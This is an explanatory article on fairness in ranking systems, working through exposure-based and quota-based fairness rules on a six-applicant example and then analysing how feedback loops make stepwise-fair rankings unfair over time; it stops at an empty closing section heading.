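# Fairness in dynamic ranking systems: why a ranking that is fair at each step can become unfair over time

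## How rankings allocate attention, and what one-shot fairness rules require

A ranking system orders items or people for someone who has to choose among them. Search engines, online shops, music services, social networks and job sites depend on ranking systems, as do recruiters who read only the first page of applicants. The people who look at the list are its users. Each item has a provider, such as a seller, a musician or a driver. A job candidate is both provider and item.

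Most ranking systems start from a relevance score, which estimates how useful an item is to the viewer. The platform usually learns this score from past clicks, purchases or hires, then sorts items from highest to lowest. According to the Probability Ranking Principle, this order maximizes expected usefulness to viewers as long as they give less attention to lower positions, but the principle does not account for how the ranking affects providers.

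Attention drops steeply down a ranked list, whatever the list contains. Researchers model this drop by giving each position a weight that represents the share of viewers who look there. The usual weight is 1/log2(rank+1), which gives 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second, 0.50 for the third and 0.36 for the sixth. An item's exposure is the sum of the weights of the positions in which it appears. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) still uses these weights, adding them up over every user's list and then averaging over a provider's catalogue. The weights are an assumption, and a platform that has measured where its own users look can use those measurements instead.

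Exposure also affects later rankings. Someone ranked high collects clicks, orders or contacts, and the platform uses these to compute its next scores. In *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) describe a first-exposed advantage, in which early feedback raises an item's estimated relevance, the higher estimate raises its later rank, and users may also favor what they see others choosing. This is a feedback loop, a process in which today's ranking changes the data, people or links behind the next one. Yet Patro and colleagues point out that most of the literature defines fairness for a single ranking or for a simple sum over several. Such a definition is a one-shot fairness rule, which takes the scores and the population of candidates as given and constrains only how places or exposure are divided among the candidates.

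### A small gap in scores and a large gap in exposure

This section illustrates all the rules with an example from *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018). Six people apply for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77 percent of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant. The men, A1, A2 and A3, form group A, and the women, B1, B2 and B3, form group B.

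Sorting by score puts group A in the first three places. Its members receive an average exposure of 0.710, compared with 0.391 for group B. Group B's average relevance is only about 4 percent lower than group A's, but its average exposure is 45 percent lower. (Singh and Joachims report a 30 percent gap, but the weights they state give 45 percent.) The difference in scores doesn't justify an exposure gap that large. The gap comes from the position weights, which would fall just as steeply if the six scores differed only in the fifth decimal place.

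The six weights add up to 3.305, which is the total exposure available. Users' expected utility, the sum of each applicant's relevance times exposure, is 2.581 under this order, the highest any order can reach.

### Rules that divide exposure

Let $u_i$ be the relevance of candidate $i$, $v_j$ the weight of place $j$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that candidate $i$ gets place $j$. The candidate's expected exposure is then

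$$e_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Exposure parity requires equal average exposure per member of each group:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} e_i \;=\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} e_i .$$

Much of the literature calls this demographic parity of exposure. No fixed order of the six applicants can satisfy it, because whichever group holds first place gets at least 1 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.743 of the available 3.305, which is more than half. The system therefore has to vary the order from one viewer to the next, which is why the definition is stated in terms of probabilities.

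Singh and Joachims use a linear program to find the best way to vary the ranking. The unknowns are the probabilities $P_{ij}$ that candidate $i$ lands in place $j$, arranged in a square table with a row for each candidate and a column for each place. Every row adds up to 1 because each candidate gets exactly one place, and every column adds up to 1 because each place holds exactly one candidate. A table like this is called doubly stochastic. The program maximizes users' expected utility, $\sum_i u_i e_i$, subject to those sums and to the fairness equation. The objective and the constraints are all linear in the $P_{ij}$, so standard solvers handle the problem efficiently, even though the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the length of the list.

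The platform can turn the table of probabilities into actual rankings because, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of ordinary rankings. The average needs at most $(N-1)^2+1$ rankings, or 26 for six candidates. The platform draws one of these rankings for each viewer, using the weights as probabilities. Parity then holds in expectation over many viewers, although each viewer's list still favors some candidates over others. Singh and Joachims advise tying the draw to the user's identity, so that the order stays the same when someone repeats a search.

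For the six applicants, one optimal solution mixes only two orders, and they differ only at the top:

- A1, B1, A2, B2, A3, B3, for 36 percent of viewers
- B1, A1, A2, B2, A3, B3, for 64 percent of viewers

Both groups now have an average exposure of 0.551. Users' expected utility falls from 2.581 to 2.570, less than half a percent, because the scores are close. Singh and Joachims also consider scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 for group A and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for group B. Exposure parity gives the same mixture of orders there, since relevance does not appear in its equation, but by the same arithmetic users would lose about 21 percent of their expected utility. Ignoring relevance is common in current evaluation practice. According to *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), measures based on item exposure alone generally count a more uniform distribution as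 fairer.

Merit-proportional exposure brings relevance in. It requires that the groups' average exposures stand in the same ratio as their average relevance:

$$\frac{\bar e_A}{\bar u_A} \;=\; \frac{\bar e_B}{\bar u_B},$$

where a bar marks an average over the group. Here the averages are 0.79 and 0.76, so group A should get about 4 percent more exposure and no more than that. The program returns the same two orders as before, with A1 on top for 45 percent of viewers instead of 36. When the scores are far apart the rule runs into a limit of its own. If a list has to contain all six applicants, the largest ratio of exposures that the position weights allow is 0.710 to 0.391, or about 1.8. With average scores of 0.81 and 0.02 the required ratio is about 40, and no ranking of the six, random or fixed, can meet it.

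Utility parity, which Basu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Fairness in Two-Sided Marketplaces*, developed at LinkedIn, equalizes the average of exposure times relevance:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} u_i e_i \;=\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} u_i e_i .$$

Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, call this rule dynamic parity of utility. They take $u_i$ to be the probability that a viewer connects with person $i$ when the network recommends that person. Then $u_i e_i$ is the expected number of new connections, and the rule equalizes expected connections per member across groups. If one group makes up two thirds of the members and another makes up the remaining third, the larger group should receive about twice as many connections.

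Merit-proportional exposure and utility parity both use relevance, but they adjust exposure in opposite directions. Because group B has slightly lower relevance scores, merit-proportional exposure gives it slightly less exposure than group A (0.540 against 0.561). Utility parity gives it slightly more (0.561 against 0.541) to make up for the lower return on each appearance. The choice of rule hardly matters when scores are this close, but the two rules will produce very different lists on a platform whose groups differ widely in estimated relevance.

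Singh and Joachims also propose a disparate impact constraint, which requires each group's expected clickthrough rate to be proportional to its average relevance. They model clicks as exposure times relevance, so the constraint multiplies each item's exposure by its relevance, then divides the group's result by its average relevance. If all members of a group had the same relevance, these two steps would cancel and leave exposure parity. They nearly cancel in the example, where A1 comes first for 37 percent of viewers, compared with 36 percent under exposure parity. Although the constraint's name suggests a rule about outcomes, in cases like this one it produces practically the same ranking as equal exposure.

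All of these equations compare group averages, so they allow large differences in exposure within a group. Under exposure parity, B1 receives 0.865 and B3 receives 0.356, though their scores are 0.77 and 0.75. The steep drop in exposure that made the original order look unfair between groups remains within group B. Singh and Joachims acknowledge the problem and suggest finer groups, down to groups of one person. Li and colleagues report the same problem on three real datasets, where some ranking methods had similar total inequality of exposure but differed in whether it was mostly between groups of providers or mostly within them.

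Two groups can also have equal average exposure over the whole list but unequal exposure near the top. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness*, require exposure parity only within the first K places, because an employer who interviews three people has no use for the fourth. The exposure-parity solution does not meet this requirement when K = 3, since group A averages 0.42 of exposure within the top three and group B averages 0.29. Group B reaches parity over the full list partly through exposure in lower places, which such an employer never reads.

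On a social network, thousands of members may be eligible for a list of twenty, so most get no place. Both Basu and colleagues and Akpinar and colleagues therefore keep the linear program but let the row sums fall below 1. Akpinar and colleagues then fill the list one place at a time. They draw a member from the column for that place, remove that member from the remaining columns, and rescale those columns. This shortcut is practical, but it does not in general reproduce the probabilities in the table, so the parity the program computed holds only approximately in the lists people see.

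### Rules on running totals

Another way around the impossibility of a fair single list is to let unfairness in one ranking offset unfairness in the next. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, call this amortized fairness. Their rule concerns individuals. If $a_i^l$ is the attention that person $i$ receives in ranking $l$ and $r_i^l$ is the person's relevance there, then over $m$ rankings the ratio

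$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m} a_i^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} r_i^l}$$

should be the same for everyone. Groups then receive attention in proportion to their relevance automatically. Where a platform suspects that its scores carry a bias it cannot correct, Biega and colleagues would set all relevances equal, which turns the rule into equal attention for all.

The method works online, one query at a time. Before each new ranking, the system computes how far each person's accumulated attention is above or below the deserved amount. It then chooses the order that minimizes the sum of those gaps while keeping at least a fraction θ of the quality of the list sorted by score. Biega and colleagues solve this as an integer program that assigns each person exactly one place, without randomization.

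Suppose the six applicants first appear in order of score. A1 has then received 1.00 of attention where 0.57 was due, and B3 has received 0.36 where 0.53 was due. If θ permits any order, an optimal second ranking is the reverse of the first: B3, B2, B1, A3, A2, A1. After these two rounds the groups have received equal total attention, but individuals have not. A1 and B3, each ranked first once and last once, have received 1.36, while A3 and B1, in the middle both times, have received 0.93, so the third ranking puts A3 and B1 first. The second ranking lowers viewers' expected utility by about 1.6 percent. A strict θ would rule out the full reversal and spread the correction over more rounds.

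Running totals can also measure income instead of attention. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a study of ride-hailing that sought equal income for drivers over time, or equal income per hour of active driving. Always serving the worst-off driver first made incomes almost equal but gave customers the worst service. A method that optimized for both drivers and customers did better, because drivers happened to end up in better positions for later requests.

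Basu and colleagues extend utility parity to many sessions and discount past utility, so that a connection gained last year counts for less than one gained today. Their linear program requires the groups' average totals to grow by equal amounts. Without discounting, this reduces to utility parity in each session, and any initial gap remains. With discounting, the group that is ahead must receive more in the current session to replace what the discount takes from its larger total, so the gap still stays the same. Only a condition on the totals themselves, such as the one in *Equity of Attention*, requires the system to make up an earlier shortfall. Controllers that track such totals as they drift fall under the choice of a long-run target.

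### Rules that count places

Group-fair top-k rules set a minimum, and sometimes a maximum, number of members from each group among the first k places, without weighting those places. The best-known is from *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017). People who test hiring software still refer to it. For example, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites it alongside fairness of exposure.

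Zehlike and colleagues begin from a target share p for a protected group. A law or a voluntary commitment supplies p. The algorithm does not derive it, and the people who apply the method have to judge for themselves that the original ranking rests on improper grounds. They then compare the list with a sequence of coin tosses in which each place goes to a protected candidate with probability p. Let $\tau_i$ be the number of protected candidates in the first $i$ places, and let $F(\tau_i; i, p)$ be the binomial probability of getting that number or fewer. The list passes if

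$$F(\tau_i;\, i,\, p) > \alpha_c \quad \text{for every prefix } i = 1, \dots, k .$$

Testing every prefix matters because recruiters stop reading at different points. In a search for copywriters on the German job site XING, the first woman appeared in seventh place. With p = 0.4 and a significance level of 10 percent, the test requires at least one woman in the first five, so the list fails.

The threshold carries a subscript because a list that has to pass k tests at level α has more than an α chance of failing at least one by bad luck. Zehlike and colleagues calculate the probability that a truly random list fails at least one test, and lower the threshold until that probability is α. For a list of 100 and p = 0.5, a level of 0.10 becomes about 0.02 per prefix. The threshold is then converted into a table of the minimum number of protected candidates in each prefix. Before any correction,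 p = 0.5 and α = 0.10 require one protected candidate by the fourth place, two by the seventh and three by the ninth. To re-rank the list, the algorithm keeps one queue per group in order of score, so nobody is placed below a lower-scoring member of the same group. At every place it takes the best protected candidate if the table requires one, and otherwise the best candidate from either queue.

For the six applicants, with women as the protected group, p = 0.5 and k = 3, the algorithm changes nothing. If a fair coin toss decided whether a man or a woman took each of the top three places, all three would go to men 12.5 percent of the time. This is above the 10 percent threshold, so the list with three men on top passes.

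That verdict looks too lenient, and the reason is that coin tosses never run out of men. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace the tosses with draws from the actual pool. If the pool holds $n$ candidates, $n_p$ of them protected, and $y$ protected candidates already stand in the first $j$ places, a random draw picks another one with probability $(n_p - y)/(n - j)$. The count in the top k then follows the hypergeometric distribution,

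$$\Pr(Y_k = y) = \binom{n_p}{y}\binom{n-n_p}{k-y}\Big/\binom{n}{k} .$$

In a random order of three men and three women, the probability of an all-male top three is 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4, or one in twenty. The list now fails at the 10 percent level, and re-ranking moves B1 up to third. Correcting for tests at several prefixes makes no difference here, since a random order of these six can fail only at third place. For longer lists, Cartier van Dissel and colleagues find the corrected threshold by shuffling the pool many times and recording the smallest tail probability in each shuffle.

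The hypergeometric and binomial tests agree when the list is a small part of a large pool. Their results begin to differ once k exceeds about a tenth of n, so the correction matters most for short applicant lists and small protected groups. The hypergeometric test also covers the bottom of the list. In one university cohort that Cartier van Dissel and colleagues examined, so many women ranked higher up that only men were left for roughly the last 30 percent of places. Only the hypergeometric test flagged this.

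Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, apply minimum and maximum shares to every run of k consecutive places, so the rule still holds for the rest of the list after an employer hires the people at the top. They also measure how far such rules can move an individual down the list. If one person from each group has to appear in every two consecutive places, A3 drops from third to fifth. They prove that in a long list where one group originally holds the whole top half, any algorithm that enforces equal shares must roughly double somebody's rank number.

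| Rule | Order of the six applicants | Exposure per member, group A | Exposure per member, group B | Users' expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by score | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | 0.710 | 0.391 | 2.581 |
| Merit-proportional exposure | A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3 (45%) or B1 A1 A2 B2 A3 B3 (55%) | 0.561 | 0.540 | 2.571 |
| Exposure parity | the same two orders, 36% and 64% | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.570 |
| Utility parity | the same two orders, 28% and 72% | 0.541 | 0.561 | 2.569 |
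| Amortized fairness, average of two rounds | by score, then reversed | 0.551 | 0.551 | 2.561 |
| FA\*IR, top three | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | 0.710 | 0.391 | 2.581 |
| hyperFA\*IR, top three | A1 A2 B1 A3 B2 B3 | 0.687 | 0.414 | 2.581 |
| One from each group in every two places | A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3 | 0.629 | 0.473 | 2.577 |

Even when the ranking strictly alternates between the groups, group B gets 25 percent less exposure, because A1 stays in first place, which gets more exposure than any other place. So a platform that reports equal numbers from each group in its top ten has not shown that the groups get equal exposure.

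### Fair lists, unequal totals

A fairness rule can hold within each list but fail when attention is added up across lists. Large platforms rank in two steps: a method that needs little computation first picks a candidate set for each user, and a model that needs more computation then orders that set. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022), a study from Twitter, shows how this can cause unfairness when some items enter far more candidate sets than others. In its example, ten users each receive a set of four producers and look only at the top one. Producer J appears in all ten sets, but the model ranks J first in only one and last in seven. Sorting by score happens to give each of the ten producers exactly one view. Shuffling each set at random treats producers equally within each list, but it gives J an expected 2.5 views, three other producers 1 each, and the remaining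 six 0.75 each.

In a larger simulation with 1,000 items, Bower and colleagues gave ten low-relevance items a much better chance of entering the candidate sets. Under random ordering, the top 1 percent of items received more than 20 percent of all views. Weighting each item by the inverse of how often it entered a set reduced that share to 2 percent. This correction is limited because an item that enters only one user's set can never get more than one view.

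Those results concern individual items. Bower and colleagues note that if every list satisfies a rule fixing each group's share of the top places, the lists combined satisfy it too. Exposure parity does not carry over this way, because it equalizes exposure per candidate within each list. Suppose two groups are equally large on the platform, but every candidate set of six contains four members of one group and two of the other. Parity gives candidates in both groups an average exposure of 0.551, so every list satisfies the rule, but the group with four members in each set receives twice as much total exposure.

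Summing exposure can also hide which users saw which items. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) describes a toy job site where six systems score about the same on a measure that compares individual users with individual jobs, but differ on five other measures that pool users or jobs, either by group or all together.

### What the rules are for, and what they hold fixed

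Most of the researchers who proposed these rules did not claim that equal exposure brings equal jobs, sales or friendships. Singh and Joachims treat exposure as a scarce resource that a platform distributes, and they borrow terms from medical trials, in which showing an item is the treatment and the click or purchase is its effect. Exposure parity and merit-proportional exposure are standards for the treatment. Singh and Joachims do not claim that any of their constraints is the right one for a given application. Biega and colleagues appeal to equity, the principle of distributive justice that what people receive should be proportional to what they contribute. Zehlike and colleagues offer FA\*IR as a tool for positive action, to implement a quota that someone else has already justified.

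LinkedIn has made the same separation company policy. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) distinguish equal treatment by the ranking model from equitable outcomes for members, and assign the outcomes to product design. They test equal treatment by predictive parity rather than exposure parity, so a given score should correspond to the same chance of success whichever group a person belongs to. They acknowledge that equal treatment may merely preserve the status quo and may even unintentionally harm underrepresented groups, and they call the decision to start there a "conscious choice".

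Exposure parity seems defensible as a standard of treatment, because a platform controls whom it shows but not whom employers hire. Unequal outcomes therefore do not refute it, but they count against the belief that treating groups equally at every step will shrink the differences between them over time.

Whether that belief is sound depends on factors the equations above leave out. They all take the relevance scores as given. Singh and Joachims assume the true relevances are known, and Biega and colleagues assume the system's scores are proportional to them. Zehlike and colleagues allow that the scores may be biased, but their algorithm still uses those scores and only limits the effect of the bias. The equations also treat the set of candidates and their group memberships as unaffected by the ranking, so nobody gains a qualification from a job the ranking led to, forms a link, or leaves.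 They use the same position weights for both groups. And the rules that equalize exposure count a unit of it as equally valuable to everyone, although one group may get more clicks, links or income from it than another.

Keeping running totals does not remove these assumptions. Amortized fairness tracks how much attention each person has received, but it calculates how much they deserved from the scores the system produced along the way. If earlier rankings placed an applicant low and their score then fell for lack of clicks, the method treats them as deserving less attention in the next round, and the totals can still balance perfectly.

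## The general test: does a fair step lead to a fair future?

Control engineering studies systems whose output feeds back into them, and it offers a simple way to include the changes that one-shot rules leave out. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes recommendation this way, and rankings of people or products fit the same description.

The state $x_t$ contains everything that the ranking at time $t$ depends on and that earlier rankings may have changed, such as relevance scores, links between people, skills, and who is on the platform. A ranking rule $\pi$ turns the state into exposure $e_t$, and an update $f$ turns both into the next state:

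$$e_t = \pi(x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, e_t).$$

A one-shot fairness rule restricts only $\pi(x_t)$, but long-run fairness is a property of the path $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, which depends on both $\pi$ and $f$. Two platforms with different $f$ can therefore satisfy the same rule every day and end up with opposite results.

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024; last revised July 2025) surveys the many definitions of fairness over time that researchers have proposed. Return parity compares the total reward each group can expect over time. Tier balancing requires that after K rounds, the hidden trait that drives people's results be statistically independent of their group, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Equal improvability requires that a limited amount of effort give rejected people the same chance of acceptance in every group.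 Other definitions stay close to one-shot rules. Meritocratic fairness, for instance, forbids favoring a less qualified candidate over a more qualified one in any round. The survey lists the tension between fairness at each step and fairness at the end as an open problem.

### What equal exposure does to two groups

Suppose a platform gives the members of two groups the same average exposure $e$ in every round. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the average number of followers per member (the same reasoning works for ratings, skill or income). Members keep a share $r$ of their followers from one round to the next. Each unit of exposure brings a member of group $g$ a fixed number $c_g$ of new followers, plus $k$ more for every follower the member already has, since popular accounts attract attention. The next round's average is then

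$$s_g' = r\,s_g + (c_g + k\,s_g)\,e .$$

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the update for the gap $D = s_A - s_B$:

$$D' = (r + ke)\,D + (c_A - c_B)\,e .$$

Groups that start equal stay equal only if $c_A = c_B$. Equal exposure closes an existing gap only if $r + ke < 1$ also holds, meaning that members lose more followers each round than their existing followers bring in. If $r + ke = 1$, the gap stays the same, and if $r + ke > 1$, the gap grows.

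Equal exposure fails when groups turn it into hires or orders at different rates, even if they start out identical. Patro and colleagues point out that employers may discriminate among candidates they have already seen, and that a restaurant gets more orders from a recommendation at peak hours than from one in mid-afternoon, though both count as the same exposure. Utility parity can make up for such differences only if the relevance scores measure them correctly.

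Equal exposure also fails when groups start with different stocks and a group with a larger stock gains more from each appearance. This can happen even when both groups have the same $c$ and $k$ and nobody discriminates.

The equations so far follow a fixed set of members, and equal exposure can fail in a further way when groups enter or leave at different rates. If group $g$ has $n_g$ members, loses a share $\ell_g$ of them each round and gains $j_g$ newcomers, then

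$$n_g' = (1 - \ell_g)\,n_g + j_g .$$

Averages per member can hide changes in $n_g$. Suppose half of group B's members have 120 followers and half have 40, for an average of 80. If the less popular half leaves, the average rises to 120, although the group has lost half its members and a quarter of its followers. Exposure per member can remain equal throughout.

*Fair Participation via Sequential Policies* (Raab, Boczar and colleagues, 2024) explains why a method that assumes a fixed population can't correct this. The paper measures unfairness by how much participation rates vary between groups. A policy affects those rates only through people's decisions to join or leave. If a method leaves out these decisions, it calculates that no policy change would affect the disparity, so the disparity gives it no basis for changing the policy. In the paper's example, this kind of update moves the policy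 in a direction that increases both the disparity and the platform's losses.

### Gap and ratio can disagree

Suppose group A starts with 100 followers per member and group B with 80, and both receive equal exposure. The gap starts at 20 followers per member and the ratio at 1.25. The table shows four possible updates.

| What one round brings | Followers after one round (A, B) | Gap | Ratio | Gap after ten rounds | Ratio after ten rounds |
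|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 new followers for each group | 200, 180 | 20 | 1.11 | 20 | 1.02 |
| New followers in proportion to current followers | 200, 160 | 40 | 1.25 | 20,480 | 1.25 |
| Fixed gains of 100 for A and 80 for B | 200, 160 | 40 | 1.25 | 220 | 1.25 |
| 100 new followers for each group, but half the old ones lapse | 150, 140 | 10 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the gap stays the same while the ratio steadily improves. In the second, the ratio stays the same while the gap doubles every round. Someone who measures only the ratio will conclude that equal exposure helps in the first case and does no harm in the second, while someone who measures only the gap will conclude that it achieves nothing in the first and does serious harm in the second.

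The gap shrinks only if group B gains more followers than group A. The ratio shrinks if B grows by a larger percentage than A, which here means gaining more than 80 percent as many followers as A does. If A gains 100 and B gains 90, the gap grows to 30 while the ratio falls to 1.18, and a platform could truthfully report either result.

The right measure should depend on what followers are worth to the people who have them. If each follower brings in a fixed amount of advertising income, the gap shows the difference in income. If the platform divides a fixed pool of attention in proportion to follower counts, the ratio determines each group's share of the attention. It seems wise to choose the measure before looking at the data, since the choice can determine whether the ranking is judged fair.

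The second and third rows are identical after one round, but group A gains more in one case because it was ahead and in the other because it converts exposure better. Distinguishing them requires a second round, after which the gap is 80 if gains are proportional to stock and 60 if they are fixed. The distinction matters because giving B enough followers to catch up would end the problem if gains are proportional, but the gap would open again if they are fixed.

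Averaging ratios over time can also hide unfairness. Suppose a job site shows employers 80 percent of qualified candidates in a busy month and 20 percent in a slow one, with the same rate for both groups each month. Group A has 100 qualified candidates in the busy month and 20 in the slow one, while group B has 20 and then 100. Both groups have an average monthly rate of 50 percent, but over the two months employers see 84 of A's 120 qualified candidates (70 percent) and only 36 of B's 120 (30 percent). The long-term benefit rate, a measure described by Gohar and colleagues, avoids this error by adding up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. As with exposure added up across lists, the total is unfair even without any feedback.

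### Where a system settles

A steady state is a state that the update leaves unchanged. In the last row of the table, 200 followers is a steady state, because half of the 200 lapse and 100 new ones arrive. It is also stable, because a group that drops to 150 moves back toward 200, reaching 175 after one round and 187.5 after two. Both groups approach 200 from any starting point, so equal exposure eventually erases any advantage one of them began with.

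A stable system can still be unfair. If half the followers lapse each round but group A gains 100 and group B gains 80, the groups settle at 200 and 160 wherever they start. In the notation above, whenever $r + ke < 1$, each group settles at

$$s_g^* = \frac{c_g\,e}{1 - r - ke},$$

so the final ratio equals the ratio of the fixed conversion rates, $c_A/c_B$. A one-time transfer of followers to group B would fade away.

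*Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) gives a general condition under which the starting distribution stops mattering. It considers loan decisions that change people's credit scores, where a person's next score depends only on the present score, the decision and the outcome. If people can eventually move from any score to any other, and scores don't run in a fixed cycle, then the distribution of scores in each group converges to a single steady distribution, wherever it started. The theorem applies to each group separately, so the groups can converge to different distributions, and the policy has to be chosen so that these are fair. The theorem also assumes that the chances of moving from one score to another stay the same over time. This is a strong assumption for rankings, where places are limited and one person's chances depend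 on everyone else's scores.

When decisions depend on the whole population, there may be several steady states. Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, study an institution that accepts everyone above a threshold and adjusts the threshold as qualification rates change. They prove that at least one steady state exists if the threshold varies smoothly with those rates and every change in a person's qualification has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Guaranteeing that there is only one requires further conditions. If there are several, two societies with the same rule and the same dynamics can end up with different qualification rates because they started with different ones.

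Chance can also determine the long-run outcome, just as the starting point can. In a Pólya urn, which researchers use to model popularity, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. If the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, the share of red eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first few draws largely determine that value.

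*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) calls a policy equalizing only if the difference between the groups' qualification rates goes to zero from every starting point. Requiring equal selection rates sometimes meets this condition where unconstrained selection fails, and sometimes prevents an equality that unconstrained selection would have reached. It can also make the groups equal at a lower level of qualification, so evaluating a rule means checking both whether the gap closes and what level the groups reach.

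### A case in which the fair step is enough

One-shot rules can lead to a fair future. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, give an example with a model of college admission that applies equally to promotion or shortlisting. Two groups of equal size contain "high" and "low" types, and there are places for a share $\alpha$ of the whole population, where $\alpha$ is less than half. The state is the share of high types in each group. High types get places first. If there are too few places for them, each group receives places in proportion to its number of high types. If places are left over, they go to low types in proportion to each group's number of low types. The researchers prove that this is the only non-random rule that puts high types first, fills every place and selects each type at the same rate in both groups.

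Everyone admitted becomes a high type in the next generation with probability $p$, whatever their group or previous type. Among those not admitted, high types stay high with a lower probability and low types stay low. On average, the system has a single steady state, in which a share $\alpha p$ of each group is high type. With places for 30 percent of people ($\alpha = 0.3$) and $p = 0.9$, a population that starts with 10 percent high types in one group and 70 percent in the other moves to 27 percent in both.

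The rule works because college benefits both groups equally and because an advantage wears off. Once there are enough places for all the high types, the gap $D$ between the groups' shares changes according to

$$D' = p\,\frac{2 - 2\alpha}{2 - X}\,D,$$

where $X$ is the sum of the two shares. In this regime $X$ is below $2\alpha$, so the multiplier is always less than $p$ and the gap shrinks. Near the steady state in the example, it shrinks by about 14 percent per generation and halves in about five. But if $p$ is 0.99, halving takes about 48 generations. A rule can pass the long-run test and still be of little use to anyone alive when it starts.

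Groups that are equal on average can also have large random gaps between them when populations are small. Pokharel and colleagues simulated 100 generations with places for only a tenth of the population. With about ten people per group, the largest gap was typically close to 20 percentage points. Because there were so few places, a gap of that size means that almost all the high types belonged to one group. With about 100 people per group, the largest gap was still about half that size.

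This result no longer holds after a small change to the update. Suppose people in the leading group who miss out on college have an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of being a high type, perhaps because successful members of their group help them find work. The admission rule stays the same and is just as fair at each step. With the numbers above and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03, the share of high types now settles at about 35 percent in the leading group and 20 percent in the other. At 0.15 or more, the trailing group ends up with no high types. If the groups start out equal, which one leads is a matter of chance. The same pattern appeared in a simulation with continuous abilities instead of two types, where a small boost for the leading group gave it about 60 percent of the places.

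These are models, so their numbers shouldn't be applied to a real platform. But they show that a fair rule can be enough under conditions we can specify, and that a small advantage outside the ranking can matter more than the rule. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, also find mixed results. In their model of repeated selection, short-term fairness can cause a large loss for the decision-maker even when the groups are nearly identical, while simple policies of investing in people can remove long-run disparities with little loss.

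### Finding the feedback loops on a platform

To apply the general test, we need to know what the update contains. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. They simulated each loop in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups of roughly equal size. The recommender had no fairness rule. It showed a user an item if it predicted enough interest, then retrained on the results. The table restates their definitions as questions about a ranking platform.

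| Loop | Question to ask | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Do people who rank low leave or stop applying? | Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | Does a high rank change people themselves, such as their skills or interests? | Interests became extreme and the groups moved apart |
| Feature | Does the ranking change what the system records about a person, even if the person stays the same? | The system stopped underestimating group 2's interest |
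| ML model | Does the system learn results only for the people or items it showed? | Prediction errors disappeared quickly for group 1 and much later for group 2 |
| Outcome | Does a high rank itself cause some of the clicks or hires that the system later treats as evidence of relevance? | Predictions drifted away from users' real interests |

The drop to 89 users occurred in a setting where Group 2 was initially less interested in the item, users who received no recommendation always left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was larger. Still, the platform started with almost equal numbers from each group and settled into a very unequal steady state.

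Some of these loops are easy to confuse. If a job candidate gains experience from a first contract, the candidate has changed, so this is an individual loop. If the contract only adds a line to the candidate's profile, and the system rewards that line, it is a feature loop. The ML model loop is absent if the training data would have been the same with yesterday's list in a different order, even if the platform retrains every night. The outcome loop matters when the system treats a click as proof of interest although the item got the click partly because it was at the top, which is one of the problems with scores learned from clicks.

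It also helps to ask whether people will change their behavior to rank higher. Pagan and colleagues call feedback loops of this kind adversarial, although the behavior may be welcome. For example, a college applicant can raise an admission test score by learning more, which improves a real qualification, or only by practicing for the test. A platform that rewards both may favor whichever group can afford more practice.

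The classification covers all 24 papers that Pagan and colleagues reviewed, but it describes effects on one person at a time and has no separate category for links between people. Gaining a follower benefits a person and, on many platforms, affects that person's next score, so it belongs to both the individual and feature loops. It also changes whom other people are likely to meet. De Pasquale and colleagues similarly criticize much of the research on recommenders for treating users as if they didn't influence one another.

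Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't mean the loop is harmful. The feature loop in the simulation removed a bias, because new observations corrected an old underestimate. A self-reinforcing loop also doesn't always grow without limit, since growth slows when a provider already reaches most of the available audience. Several loops can operate together. On a job site, a low rank can deprive a candidate of experience, leave the system without data on their work, and discourage them from applying again. For each loop it finds, a platform has to measure, separately for each group, how much a unit of exposure adds, whether existing advantages increase that amount, how quickly the gains fade, and who leaves.

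## When clicks set the next scores

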